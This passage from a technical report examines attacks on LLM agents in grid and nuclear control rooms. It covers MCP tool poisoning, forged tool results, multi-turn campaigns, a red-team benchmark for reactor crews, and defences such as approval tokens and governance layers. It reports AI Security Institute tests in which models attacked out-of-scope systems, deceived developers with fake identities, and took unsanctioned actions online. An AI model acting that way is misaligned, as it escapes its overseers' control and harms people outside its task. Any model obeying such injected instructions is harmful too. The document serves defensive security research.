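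Sometimes the whole server is fake. A hurried user could easily install `mcp-server-filesytem`, which is missing one letter, in place of the real file server. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% included instructions to run code directly from a GitHub address without verifying its integrity. Utilities presumably install control-room software with more care, but an engineer trying out an agent on a planning workstation might well follow such a guide.

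A tool with an accurate name and description can still deceive the agent through its results. It might return a false error saying that the agent must take another step before it can get the answer. It might return a fake message from the user saying that the old task is finished and a more urgent one is waiting. Or it might return a notice that sends the agent to a replacement tool, which the attacker controls. Such a notice can look ordinary because vendors do retire tools.

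### How often the deceptions work

MCP Security Bench measures how often these tricks work on models. It uses 405 attack tools, made by altering 304 working tools from a public platform for MCP servers. Its 2,000 test cases combine these attack tools with 65 user tasks, in fields such as travel and IT, and six attacker goals, such as killing a running process. The benchmark actually runs the tools, then inspects the workspace to see whether the attacker achieved the goal.

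Attacks succeeded 40% of the time on average across ten models. The table shows eight of the 12 attack types and gives separate figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, whose results differ greatly from the average.

| Attack | Average of ten models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in a tool's description | 20.2% | 48.9% |
| Tool asks for information it does not need | 76.5% | 98.8% |
| Result pretends to come from the user | 45.7% | 0.3% |
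| Result contains a false error | 39.2% | 1.3% |
| Instruction hidden in retrieved data | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| Look-alike name, then a false error | 14.6% | 0.0% |
| Praise in the description, then a request for unneeded information | 42.5% | 86.3% |
| Notice of a replacement tool, which asks for unneeded information | 53.8% | 75.0% |

The high figures for unneeded information are less alarming than they look because the tool in the team's example requests the name of the language model, which the agent has little reason to withhold. The same weakness would matter more if a tool requested the utility's network model.

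GPT-5 almost never obeyed a tool result that pretended to be the user or reported a false error, but it obeyed nearly half of the instructions in tool descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed 8% of the instructions that impersonated the user and 52% of those in descriptions. This is probably because the benchmark's agents receive tool descriptions as part of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, and developers train models to give those instructions priority. If so, much of the progress against injected documents may not carry over to poisoned descriptions.

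The 14.6% success rate for look-alike names probably understates how often agents choose the wrong tool. The team counted a success only if the agent called the look-alike and obeyed its false error. GPT-5 ignored nearly all false errors, so its score of zero doesn't show which tool it called. In the attack that put praise in the tool's description, GPT-5 called the praised tool and gave it the information in 86% of cases, even though the genuine tool was also available. For a grid operator, calling the wrong tool may be harmful by itself, as with the false line rating.

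Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, because they are better at using tools and following instructions. The evidence for this is mixed. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the lowest average attack rate, at 20%, but it completed only 34% of the users' tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out many of the attacks. GPT-5 completed 84% of the tasks and still had a below-average attack rate. All ten models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably resist these fixed attacks better. None of the tasks involved industrial equipment.

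### Three weaknesses in the protocol

Maloyan and Namiot argue that part of the risk comes from MCP itself and would remain even if no server had bugs. In their January 2026 analysis of the December 2024 specification, they identify three weaknesses.

Each server declares its own capabilities, and the client has no authoritative source to check them against. A server that has declared only that it supplies data can later make other kinds of requests, and the specification does not require the client to refuse them.

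Another is sampling, which reverses the usual direction of requests by letting a server send text to the operator's model and receive the reply. A diagnostics server could use this to summarise a fault log without running a model of its own. But the server can label its text as coming from the user, and the model then cannot distinguish it from the operator's own request. Maloyan and Namiot examined three widely used host applications, and none showed people which messages had come from a server.

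The third weakness is implicit trust between servers. Results from every server enter the same context, and the specification sets no boundary between them, so a reply from the weather server can prompt a call to the switching server.

Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios, comparing agents that used MCP tools with agents that called equivalent tools directly. Attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time with MCP and 26.4% without it. The gap was widest for attacks that spread from one server to another, which succeeded 61.3% of the time with MCP and 19.7% without it. Attacks through sampling, which has no equivalent outside MCP, succeeded 67.2% of the time. The success rate of attacks from a single malicious server also rose with the number of servers, from 47.8% when it was alone to 78.3% when it was one of five.

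MCP plausibly makes attacks easier, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The same malicious text in a tool's result succeeded in 52.1% of cases with MCP and 28.4% without. The analysis does not really explain this difference, since the model reads much the same words either way, and the models tested date from 2024.

Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension, AttestMCP, that adds signed certificates for each server's capabilities, authenticated messages, labels that identify text from servers, and a rule that the user must approve any flow of data between servers. They report that it cuts the overall attack success rate to 12.4%. This looks optimistic because their 8.7% figure for attacks between servers under AttestMCP matches their result for a complete ban on such flows, under which agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks. With user approval, which is AttestMCP's default, the rate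 in the same comparison is 31.7%, and even that assumes users read every approval request carefully. A certificate also offers no protection if a certified server passes on malicious content.

### What later versions of MCP changed

The standard's maintainers have since revised it, though not mainly to fix these weaknesses. The November 2025 revision added guidance on tool names and let users grant permissions in smaller steps (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It also made sampling more powerful by allowing tool calls within it.

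The July 2026 revision reversed course and deprecated sampling, so it still works but developers should not build it into new software (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). In its announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) promised at least twelve months before any removal and gave no security reason for the decision. Servers may now send requests to the client only while they are handling a call from it. This prevents unprompted requests, but a malicious server can wait for the agent's next call.

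The revision also tightened the rules on logins. Clients must not reuse credentials with a different authorisation server, and they must check the issuer of a login response if the response includes one. Requests sent over the web must now repeat the tool's name in a header, and servers must reject any request whose header does not match its body. A utility's gateway could use the header to block `open_line` without reading the rest of the message. But the matching rule would not catch a call that opened the wrong line, because the tool's name would be the same in both places.

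Neither list of changes includes capability attestation or isolation between servers, so servers still describe their own capabilities, and results from all of them can still end up in the same context.

### A confused deputy at the switching server

The weather server from the earlier example has no permission to operate anything on the grid, but the utility's agent does, because operators use it to send switching commands. When the agent requests a forecast for L-214, the weather server returns a false error message that the forecast will be available once the line is open. If the agent treats the message as true, it calls `open_line` with its own credential. The switching server finds the credential valid and passes on the command.

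The agent has become the confused deputy that David C warned about. The attacker has not stolen a password or forged a message. The switching server correctly identifies the agent as the sender, but it cannot tell on whose behalf the agent is acting. The stricter login rules in the 2026 revision would not prevent this, because the agent's credential is genuine and goes to the right server.

Telling the agent to be careful helps only a little. When Maloyan and Namiot told agents never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, the success rate of attacks between servers fell from 61.3% to 47.2%. The host is a better place for a safeguard because every call to a server passes through it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues reviewed existing defences for MCP and found that most protect individual tools, with persistent gaps at the host, in the network connection and in the supply of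 servers. A utility that writes its own host can add a check there without waiting for a new version of the protocol.

### Errors that pass every format check

Agents also misroute commands without any help from an attacker. Some choose the wrong tool, as Grid-Mind's agent sometimes did. Even with the right tool, an agent still has to fill in the arguments. An operator who wants to open L-214 may get this call:

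```json
{"tool": "open_line",
 "arguments": {"line": "L-241"}}
```

L-241 is a real line and the agent has permission to switch it, so a schema check and a list of permitted tools would both accept the call. Gaire and colleagues classify a valid call with the wrong parameters as a safety failure rather than a security breach, but they note that one can lead to the other.

A call can also omit part of the operator's request. Suppose three identical lines carry 300 megawatts each, and each is rated for 500. Before a storm, an operator asks what would happen if two of them failed, but the agent requests a simulation with only one line out. The tool correctly reports no overload, because the other two lines would carry 450 megawatts each. But the operator asked about two failures, which would leave the last line to carry 900 megawatts, 80% above its rating. Similar omissions have occurred in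 tests, such as the missing reactive load in the Oak Ridge study.

The July 2026 revision of MCP may create another source of error. It removed sessions, so a server that keeps a network in memory between calls, as RTE's does, would have to give each network an identifier for the language model to pass back with every request. The MCP project considers this more powerful because the language model can combine identifiers from different tools. But it can also pass back the wrong identifier, so an agent that holds one for today's grid and another for a 2030 planning model could run an otherwise correct study on the wrong network.

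In *A-CPES*, the proposed framework for energy agents, Zhang and colleagues list eight ways such agents could fail, including two subtler errors. They present all eight as testable predictions, not observed failures.

A switching sequence can end in a safe state but pass through an unsafe one. For example, a substation needs 400 megawatts and receives it over lines A and B, each rated for 500. Engineers want to take A out of service and bring in line C, which has the same rating. Before and after the change, the substation has two lines and could survive the loss of either. If the agent opens A before it closes C, B carries the whole load until C closes. The load is within B's rating, but a single fault on B would black out the substation. If the agent closes C first, the substation always has at least two lines. Both sequences contain the same two commands and finish in the same state, so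 a check of the final state cannot distinguish them. Researchers could measure how often agents make this mistake without using a live grid, because a simulator can calculate every intermediate state.

The other prediction concerns agents that hand work to one another. Suppose a 50-megawatt battery is available for the evening peak. One agent promises all 50 megawatts to the transmission operator as reserve, while another, working for the company that manages the battery, sells the same 50 to a local network. Each message is valid, and the accounts show 100 megawatts of reserve. The shortage appears only when both buyers call on the battery, most likely during an emergency. Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to the way agents delegate tasks while running. People can also promise the same capacity twice, so the more basic cause is probably the lack of a shared register of commitments.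 Agents could make the problem worse by making such deals faster than anyone reconciles the accounts.

### Acting outside the assigned scope

An agent may understand its instructions and name its targets correctly, yet act on systems without permission. The best measurements of this behaviour come from cybersecurity tests. In one published on 28 September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) placed models in a simulated security test and observed whether they attacked software outside the test's scope.

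A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also created false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated target outside them.

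AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks, so the public version of Astra would be less likely to succeed. AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation, because a model may behave differently when it notices signs of a simulation than when it thinks the targets are real.

However, models sometimes act even when the targets are real. In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. OpenAI describes a case from AISI's testing in which GPT-5.6 Sol made a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet. AISI counted the model's actions as unsanctioned because they involved outside services and were unnecessary for the task.

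The 29.2% comes from AISI's test of models doing security work, in which attacking systems is part of the job and the only question is which systems. It does not estimate how often a grid agent would operate equipment outside its area. A grid agent usually has a routine task and a short list of tools, and it cannot attack a software project it has no way to reach. The figure also covers only one model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI was testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December 2026.

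The test does show that a written scope is not a reliable boundary. A utility that tells its agent to operate only the northern region, but gives it a credential for the whole grid, is relying on the model to follow the instruction. The rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra suggests a utility should repeat its own tests whenever it changes models, since a more capable model may be worse at staying within its limits.

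Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Utilities use a lot of software that sends automatic replies, and an agent could mistake a ticketing system's acknowledgement for a supervisor's consent to open a line.

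The classifiers that were disabled would offer a utility less reassurance, even when turned on, than they offer OpenAI's other customers, because they look for signs of a cyberattack, such as malicious code. A command to open a line in the wrong region contains no such signs, so the classifiers would probably let it through.

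## Sustained pressure on a team of operator agents

An altered work order gives an attacker one chance to mislead an agent. In a campaign, the attacker sends a series of messages and adjusts each one to the agent's earlier reactions. The early messages may be harmless on their own but create a false background that makes a later request look routine. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), which proposes a defence for such cases, warns that harmful intent may become clear only when earlier requests and tool runs are considered together. A filter that checks each message separately could therefore miss it.

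A utility may also divide the work among several agents. If a campaign misleads one of them, the others might catch the error or act on it.

### When more messages help the attacker

Jailbreak attacks generally succeed more often in tests as the number of turns increases, according to *MultiBreak* (2026). The effect may come from a few techniques. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) took 4,371 attacks that people had written against a simulated bank's payment agent and replayed them on 14 current models, giving each model either the attacker's last message alone or the whole sequence. The test counted payments to forbidden recipients.

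In one category of attack, successes rose from 1 in 2,184 replays with the last message alone to 112 in 2,183 with the full sequence. In nearly all of the 112, the attacker had forged a tool result to make it appear that the bank had already verified the recipient. In the other categories combined, successes rose only from 9 to 18, with more than 35,000 replays under each condition. The earlier messages seem to matter when they let the attacker fake something the agent relies on, such as a completed check. A false record of a colleague's approval could fool a control-room agent in the same way.

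### How errors spread between agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measures the effect of teamwork by dividing the team's error rate by that of a single agent. A ratio above 1 means the team has a higher error rate than the single agent.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control* (2026), Cha, Kim and colleagues at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) tested GPT-4o without an attacker. They had it shut down and restart a simulated reactor 100 times as a single agent and 100 times as a team of leader, planner and executor. The single agent completed 66.12% of the task and the team 78.46%, so the team left about 0.64 times as much unfinished. These figures are probably average shares of the procedure, since 100 runs cannot produce a success rate of 66.12%. The leader stopped faulty plans before they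 reached the simulator, but it sometimes rejected so many that the work stalled.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *From Spark to Fire*. They planted one error, an outdated notice about a data source, in six common frameworks for building agent teams. In five of them, every agent adopted the error, even in teams with designated reviewers. In two frameworks organised around a supervisor, an error that began with the supervisor reached everyone, while one that began with a worker reached 10% to 16% of the team. The test was harsher than an ordinary mistake because the researchers put the error in the first agent's standing instructions.

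Xie and colleagues model each agent that repeats the error as a separate chance for the listening agent to adopt it. They estimate that chance at 37% per round in teams where all the agents talk to one another. An agent that hears the error from three others would then adopt it with probability 1 − (1 − 0.37)^3, or 75%, even if all three got it from the same source. A person might question a doubtful result, but an agent typically accepts it as a valid premise, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots, which makes them worse at correcting one another.

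### A simulated nuclear control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two problems by running campaigns against a team. The researchers work at KAERI and the Korean company AIM Intelligence. In each run, a single language model plays all five members of a nuclear control-room crew. The senior reactor operator has final command. The reactor operator runs the reactor side, the turbine operator runs the steam side, and a field operator does minor jobs around the plant. A safety technical advisor reviews the others' decisions.

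The plant is a text simulator that updates 14 variables, such as coolant temperature, by fixed rules. It tracks six critical safety functions:

- control of the nuclear reaction
- removal of heat from the core
- a heat sink to carry that heat away
- integrity of the reactor coolant system
- integrity of the containment
- control of radioactivity

Each function is intact, degraded or lost. An attack succeeds only if a function is lost, which ends the run, so measuring harm does not depend on a language model's opinion of what the agents wrote. A tamper-evident log lets the researchers trace each loss to a particular message. The simulator is too abstract to support conclusions about real reactor physics, so the benchmark mainly tests how the agents coordinate under attack.

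The attacker can pose as an outside body such as a regulator, pose as a manager or maintenance worker, send false vendor documents, or control an auxiliary agent that the operators may consult. A session lasts up to ten turns. After each turn, the attacker learns whether a safeguard blocked the message, roughly how the agents responded, and whether any safety function was disturbed. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrote the attacks. They fall into four families: false authority, urgency, gradual escalation, and attempts to extract or exploit hidden system information.

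Software assigns each action an authority class based on the type of action, the equipment and the state of the plant, so the agents cannot decide for themselves how serious an action is. A minor adjustment to a safety system, for example, is class L2 in normal operation and L4 in an emergency, and bypassing a safety system is always forbidden. Higher classes need approval from a simulated human, which is only a set of rules, so the results provide little evidence about whether a real approver would notice an attack.

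### How often the team lost a safety function

To compare four models on the same attacks, Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded sessions against each:

| Model | Sessions with a loss | Rate | Weakest against | Strongest against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 | 11.4% | False authority (22.6%) | Gradual escalation (4.9%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8.7% | False authority (16.1%) | Hidden information (3.4%) |
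| Gemma 4 26B | 18 | 12.1% | Urgency (16.7%) | Gradual escalation (7.3%) |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 | 11.4% | Urgency (16.7%) | False authority (6.5%) |

Fifty sessions, about a third, defeated at least one model, and none defeated all four.

These rates probably understate the danger from a live attacker, who could adapt. The attacking model succeeded in 23.7% of the new sessions it generated against GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5% of those against Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude had the lowest loss rate in the replay but did much worse than GPT in the new sessions. The recorded set also excludes sessions with fewer than three attacker turns, which would have removed attacks that succeeded quickly. Some of the recorded attacks were developed against one seed model, so the set may be biased towards that model's weaknesses.

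Almost all losses occurred within the first three turns, and the published results do not include the benchmark's single-message mode. NRT-Bench therefore shows that short campaigns can work, but not that long ones work better than a single message. It also gives no loss rate for teams that faced no attacker. That omission matters most in the accident scenario, where a team could lose a safety function just by handling the accident badly. All four models are fairly small, and the larger models of late 2026 might do better.

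### Defences that depend on the model

The benchmark has ten optional guardrails, including a check on the sender's identity, a two-person rule for serious actions and a requirement to cite a procedure. The published comparison switches all ten on or off together, so it cannot show which ones help. The published results cover runs where the safety advisor was absent or had an advisory role, but not the benchmark's two modes with stronger veto powers.

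The table shows how often newly generated attacks caused a loss. Each figure is based on about 72 sessions. The accident is a small leak of reactor coolant.

| Starting state | Guardrails | GPT, no advisor | GPT, advisor | Claude, no advisor | Claude, advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Off | 26.4% | 18.1% | 38.2% | 33.3% |
| Normal | On | 20.8% | 1.4% | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| Accident | Off | 23.6% | 40.3% | 40.8% | 33.3% |
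| Accident | On | 29.2% | 29.2% | 44.4% | 33.3% |

Lee and colleagues emphasize the second row most. With the guardrails on, adding the advisor cut GPT's losses from 15 sessions to 1, while Claude's rose from 24 to 31. In the logs, Claude's advisor approved many requests based on false authority that GPT's advisor vetoed. Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify a guardrail separately from the model it protects.

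The conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence that the advisor harmed Claude is weak. A rise of seven sessions out of 72 could easily be chance, and the advisor lowered Claude's loss rate in the other three settings. GPT had the clearest increase, from 17 lost sessions to 29 when the advisor was added in the accident scenario without guardrails. Averaged over the four settings, the advisor lowered both models' loss rates by about 3 percentage points. The effect seems to depend on the state of the plant as well as the model, so a utility that tested its defences only in normal operation could badly misjudge how they would perform in an emergency.

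Together, the guardrails lowered GPT's average loss rate from 27.1% to 20.2%, while Claude's barely changed, going from 36.4% to 38.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest that Claude's agents more often wrote unstructured prose that the guardrails could not classify. This is plausible, but they have not tested it, and it is hard to reconcile with their rule that the software classifies every action that changes the plant.

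They also credit a hard-coded lock with keeping both models' loss rates under 15% when attackers tried to hide alarms on the pressuriser, which controls the coolant's pressure. But the lock was off in half of those sessions, and Gemma lost 7 of 18 such sessions in the replay.

### Whether similar totals mean similar weaknesses

The models' replay totals are within 3.4 percentage points of each other, yet the models mostly failed in different sessions. Only one model failed in 37 of the sessions, two failed in 11, and three failed in 2. Lee and colleagues describe the weaknesses as nearly disjoint. If so, a utility could not assume that two models with the same score would fail against the same attacks.

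However, chance would also produce low overlap when each model fails only about a tenth of the time. If the four models had failed independently at their measured rates, the expected number of sessions defeating at least one of them would have been about 55, and the expected number defeating all four would have been 0.02. The actual numbers were 50 and 0, so the failures overlapped slightly more than chance predicts. The fact that no session defeated all four is practically no evidence that the models have different weaknesses. Each model also ran only once, and a second run of the same model might well have failed in different sessions too.

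The payment test is clearer evidence of shared weaknesses. Uchibeke reports that few attacks carried over from one model to another, and no attack defeated more than five of the 14. But the 130 successes with full message sequences came from only 73 attacks, whereas about 127 would be expected if the successes had fallen on attacks at random. The forged verification result alone worked on seven models from five developers.

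Two models can fail against a similar number of attacks without sharing the same weaknesses. In a small test, models with similar weaknesses can also fail against different attacks by chance. To find out whether models in a control room share weaknesses, researchers would need to run each model several times on the same attacks and compare how much failures overlap between models with how much they overlap between repeated runs of one model.

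### Whether mixing models protects a team

Lee and colleagues suggest that a panel of all four models, with each able to veto any action, would have blocked all 50 successful attacks. They call this an upper bound, and it is a generous one, because a model that survived a session did not necessarily veto the action that caused another model's loss. Its own team may never have proposed that action. They did not test the panel or any other mixed team, since one model always filled all five roles.

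Requiring all four models to approve an action would also block some necessary actions. If each model independently refused 5% of them, the panel would refuse about 19% (1 − 0.95^4). In an accident, refusing to start emergency cooling could be as dangerous as a successful attack.

Experiments on other tasks give mixed results. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, had three agents solve hard maths problems and revise their answers after reading each other's. In a team of Llama models with one hostile member, at least one honest agent abandoned a correct answer on 31% of the problems that the honest agents had all solved at first. Replacing an honest Llama with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b cut this to 6%, though part of the improvement may have come from gpt-oss-120b being better at maths. But mixing models lowered accuracy when gpt-oss-120b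 was the hostile member. In a separate comparison, the honest agents' final accuracy was 42% in an all-Llama team, 71% with an honest gpt-oss-120b and 22% with a hostile one.

*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit in teams that wrote code, screened job applicants and reviewed scientific papers. Mixed teams still converged on similar judgements, because models from different developers often shared the same blind spots. In the hiring task, a biased agent still influenced the other agents' judgements after the researchers had removed it from the team. An operator who discovers a compromised agent may therefore have to reset the whole team.

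Using different models in a team is more promising when each one judges an action before reading the others' opinions. Once the agents discuss the action, one can persuade the rest, and much of the benefit of having different models may be lost. Even independent judgements are of limited use if all the models receive the same forged approval.

Testing each model alone would not show a utility how a mixed team would behave. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) reports that mixing models can make a team's decisions more or less variable, depending on the models, and that a small hostile model can reverse the outcome. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) predicted how errors would spread by measuring how agents responded to faulty input. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the results, but all the base models were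 versions of Qwen. Developers' system cards contain almost no tests of agent teams, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. For now, a utility that wants to deploy a mixed team would have to attack that exact team in a simulator, with its own guardrails switched on.

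## Limiting what an agent may call

Filters, training and mixed teams all aim to stop an agent from proposing a harmful call. A utility can also limit which calls its systems accept from the agent, whatever it proposes. Ordinary program code enforces these limits, so persuasive text has no effect on them. But the code applies only the rules someone wrote, and a harmful command can comply with all of them.

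### Permissions at five levels

Authentication establishes who sent a request, and authorisation determines what the sender may do. When an agent sends the switching server a command to open a line, the server authenticates the agent by its credential, then checks whether the agent has permission for that command. Under the principle of least privilege, every user or program should have only the permissions its task requires.

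*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which developers can apply the principle to an agent. In a control room, they might work like this:

- Tool inventory: an agent that only studies outages never sees `open_line`.
- Invocation: an agent that has `open_line` can call it only at the switching stage of a job.
- Argument: the agent can open lines in the northern region and nowhere else.
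- Data: a tool returns the flows that a study needs but leaves out customers' names.
- Delegation: an agent that passes on part of a job passes on only the permissions for that part.

According to *PRISM* (2026), mainstream agents get permission to use every available tool once, at the start of a session. PRISM's method works out which tools each role needs by withholding some and estimating how the chance of success changes. It cut the permissions per role by 78.3%, and the agents still completed 78.2% of their tasks. By the paper's measure, the damage a hijacked agent could do fell to 15.9% of the level under full access.

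*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks that all restrict which tools an agent can see but do not, by default, check the argument values in each call. A utility that builds on such a framework would itself have to add the rule about the northern region.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal to deny every agent at least one of three abilities: reading private data, reading untrusted content and communicating with the outside. An agent with all three is especially dangerous. A utility could adapt the rule by never giving the same agent access to both contractors' work orders and `open_line`. The drawback is that a person or a separate program would then have to do the switching.

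### An identity of its own

The quickest way to give an agent access is to lend it an operator's login, which *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute NIST, describes as common. Suppose a shift operator does this and the agent opens the wrong line. The switching log shows the operator's name, so investigators cannot tell from it whether the operator or the agent sent the command. The utility cannot shut the agent out without locking the operator out too. The agent could also use every permission the operator has, even if its task required only one or two.

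An agent identity avoids these problems. The agent gets its own identifier, credentials and permissions, with a recorded link to the person or system it works for. The utility can then revoke the agent's access without revoking the operator's, and can see from the log that the agent sent the command on the operator's behalf.

The agent's credentials should also expire quickly. A static key proves only that the sender has a copy of it, and NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. An intruder who finds a key in an old log can probably still use it if it is valid for a year, but a token that lasts five minutes will almost certainly have expired. A utility can also issue tokens that only one server accepts, or that work only if the sender proves it holds a matching private key. CyberScoop reports that five countries' cyber agencies recommend short-lived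 credentials and a verified cryptographic identity for each agent.

Standards for much of this already exist. OAuth 2.0, which MCP uses, issues limited access tokens, and SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities. NIST considers them a sound starting point. The Frontier Model Forum is more doubtful, because traditional frameworks such as OAuth assume that a program behaves predictably. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how anyone can set least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable.

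This is less of a problem in a control room than in an office, because engineers can list most of the tools an agent will need before they install it. They still lack an official worked example. In November 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) was still collecting comments and had not drafted a project description, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses SI ("super intelligence") to mean AI.

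An agent's calls have to be checked as well as its identity, because having an identity does not make the agent harder to mislead. The agent that obeyed the weather server's false error message had its own valid credential.

### A call's path through a governance layer

A developer can write in the prompt that certain tools require permission, but the model may ignore that instruction. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports a test in which three OpenAI models attempted a forbidden call at least 99.4% of the time when the conversation contained a forged record, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. The software that runs the tools can refuse such a call whichever model makes it, if every call must pass through that software.

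Mylonas and colleagues built this kind of check into their digital twin of the Greek transmission network. They call it a governance layer, and it sits between the language model and the tools. Suppose an operator asks what would happen if line 12 failed at 6 p.m., and the model produces this call:

```json
{"tool": "simulate_line_outage",
 "arguments": {"line": 12, "time": "2026-11-12T18:00"}}
```

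The layer handles the call in the following order:

1. It parses the model's output as data and never runs it as code.
2. It looks for the tool on a whitelist, the list of tools the agent may use. An invented or forbidden tool name goes no further.
3. It checks the arguments against the tool's schema. An impossible time, such as 25:00, fails here.
4. It looks for an identical call earlier in the same request, so that the agent cannot keep repeating itself.
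5. It checks whether the tool has side effects, meaning that it changes something or starts a process. If so, the layer holds the call until the operator approves it.
6. It runs the tool, summarises the result and records what happened.

The agent also has a step budget, five by default, which counts attempted calls as well as completed ones. When the budget runs out, the layer makes the model give a final answer. The budget prevents endless loops but doesn't make any single call safer, and one wrong command to a breaker can cause an outage.

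The layer also controls the numbers in the answer. It gives the model each result as a labelled fact, such as F1, with a unit, a time and a source. The model must write F1 in place of the number, which the layer then fills in. If the model writes a number anyway, the layer withholds the answer and sends a plain summary of the results. This partly addresses the mismatch that the Oak Ridge team found between models' advice and the solver's numbers. The model still writes the rest of the text, so it could put the correct prices beside two options and call the more expensive one cheaper.

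### Why approval for line 12 does not cover line 21

The outage simulation counts as a side-effect action in the Greek system, so the layer holds the call and creates an approval token. With some invented details, the token's record might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| User | Operator 3 |
| Session | 4410 |
| Tool | `simulate_line_outage` |
| Arguments | Line 12, 12 November 2026, 18:00 |
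| Valid for | 300 seconds, one use |

The operator sees the proposed call on the dashboard and approves it there. Typing "yes" in the chat has no effect. Suppose a planted instruction then leads the agent to send the token with line 21 instead of line 12. The layer compares the new call with the record and refuses it because the line does not match, although the user, session and tool do. A simulation of line 21 would need a new token, and the operator would see "line 21" before approving it.

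The original call for line 12 goes through once. If the agent sends it again, the layer rejects it because the token is already marked as used. If two copies arrive at the same moment, only one goes through. An unused token expires after 300 seconds.

If the approval had covered only the tool or the session, the call for line 21 would have gone through. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examined ten agent runtimes, the programs that run an agent's tools. In four of the eight where this weakness could be measured, someone could still change what would be executed after it was approved. The paper compares the remedy to European payment rules, which tie a customer's approval code to the amount and the payee. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes an alternative in which the system stores the complete call and executes the stored copy after approval, so the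 agent cannot send different arguments.

Neither design verifies that line 12 was the right line. In three of the Greek study's test runs, the operator's request named two lines, but the agent proposed a simulation with only one. The layer followed its rule and held the incorrect call for approval exactly as proposed. Catching such an error depends on the person who approves the call.

### Results on the Greek network

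In their September 2026 study, Mylonas and colleagues tested the system on 118 tasks, ranging from reading load data to resisting attacks. The digital twin has 35 buses and 46 lines and uses real measurements. The main model, Mistral-Nemo 12B, attempted every task five times (590 runs). In a separate comparison, this model and three others each attempted every task three times (1,416 runs).

The team checked each run against four rules:

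- the agent used no tool from outside the whitelist
- it stayed within its step budget
- each side-effect action had approval before it ran
- every number in an answer came from the tools' results or the arguments of the call

All four held in every run of both tests, which the team checked against the stored records rather than the model's own reports. The model was less reliable. In the 590 runs, it completed 93.7% of all tasks, and it chose the right tool and arguments 96.5% of the time on the tasks where the team scored this. Across the four models, task success ranged from 89.8% to 94.1%. The smallest model did best, but the team had developed the prompt with it.

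The checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, compared with about 1.9 seconds for the language model. The figure for the checks does not include the time an operator takes to approve a call, which would be the main delay in a control room.

The team also ran the tasks without the layer, and then with the layer but with a simple rule-based program in place of the language model. Each version had 354 runs:

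| Result | Full system | No layer | No language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unapproved side-effect action | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Runs over the step budget | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Answers whose numbers the results supported | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 | 199 of 199 |
| Success on ordinary analysis tasks | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |

Without the layer, all 45 runs that required approval took an unapproved action. This is less serious than it sounds, because removing the layer also removed the means of asking for approval, so any run that used a gated tool would count as unapproved. The drop in supported numbers is more informative, though it has several causes. The model without the layer received raw data instead of summaries and could write numbers freely.

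The last column shows how much the language model added. The rule-based program completed 77.4% of the ordinary tasks. It could not complete any of the multi-step ones, which accounted for many of its failures. For simple requests, a utility might get most of the benefit without a language model.

### What each control contributed

An ablation is a test that switches off one part of a system to see what that part contributes. Mylonas and colleagues switched off each of the four controls on calls in turn, using the tasks that depended on it:

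| Control switched off | What happened |
|---|---|
| Schema check | 18 of 36 malformed requests went through to execution |
| Whitelist | All 9 calls to tools outside the whitelist got past the check |
| Approval gate | All 45 side-effect calls executed without approval |
| Step budget | 33 of 78 runs exceeded five steps, and one made 14 calls |

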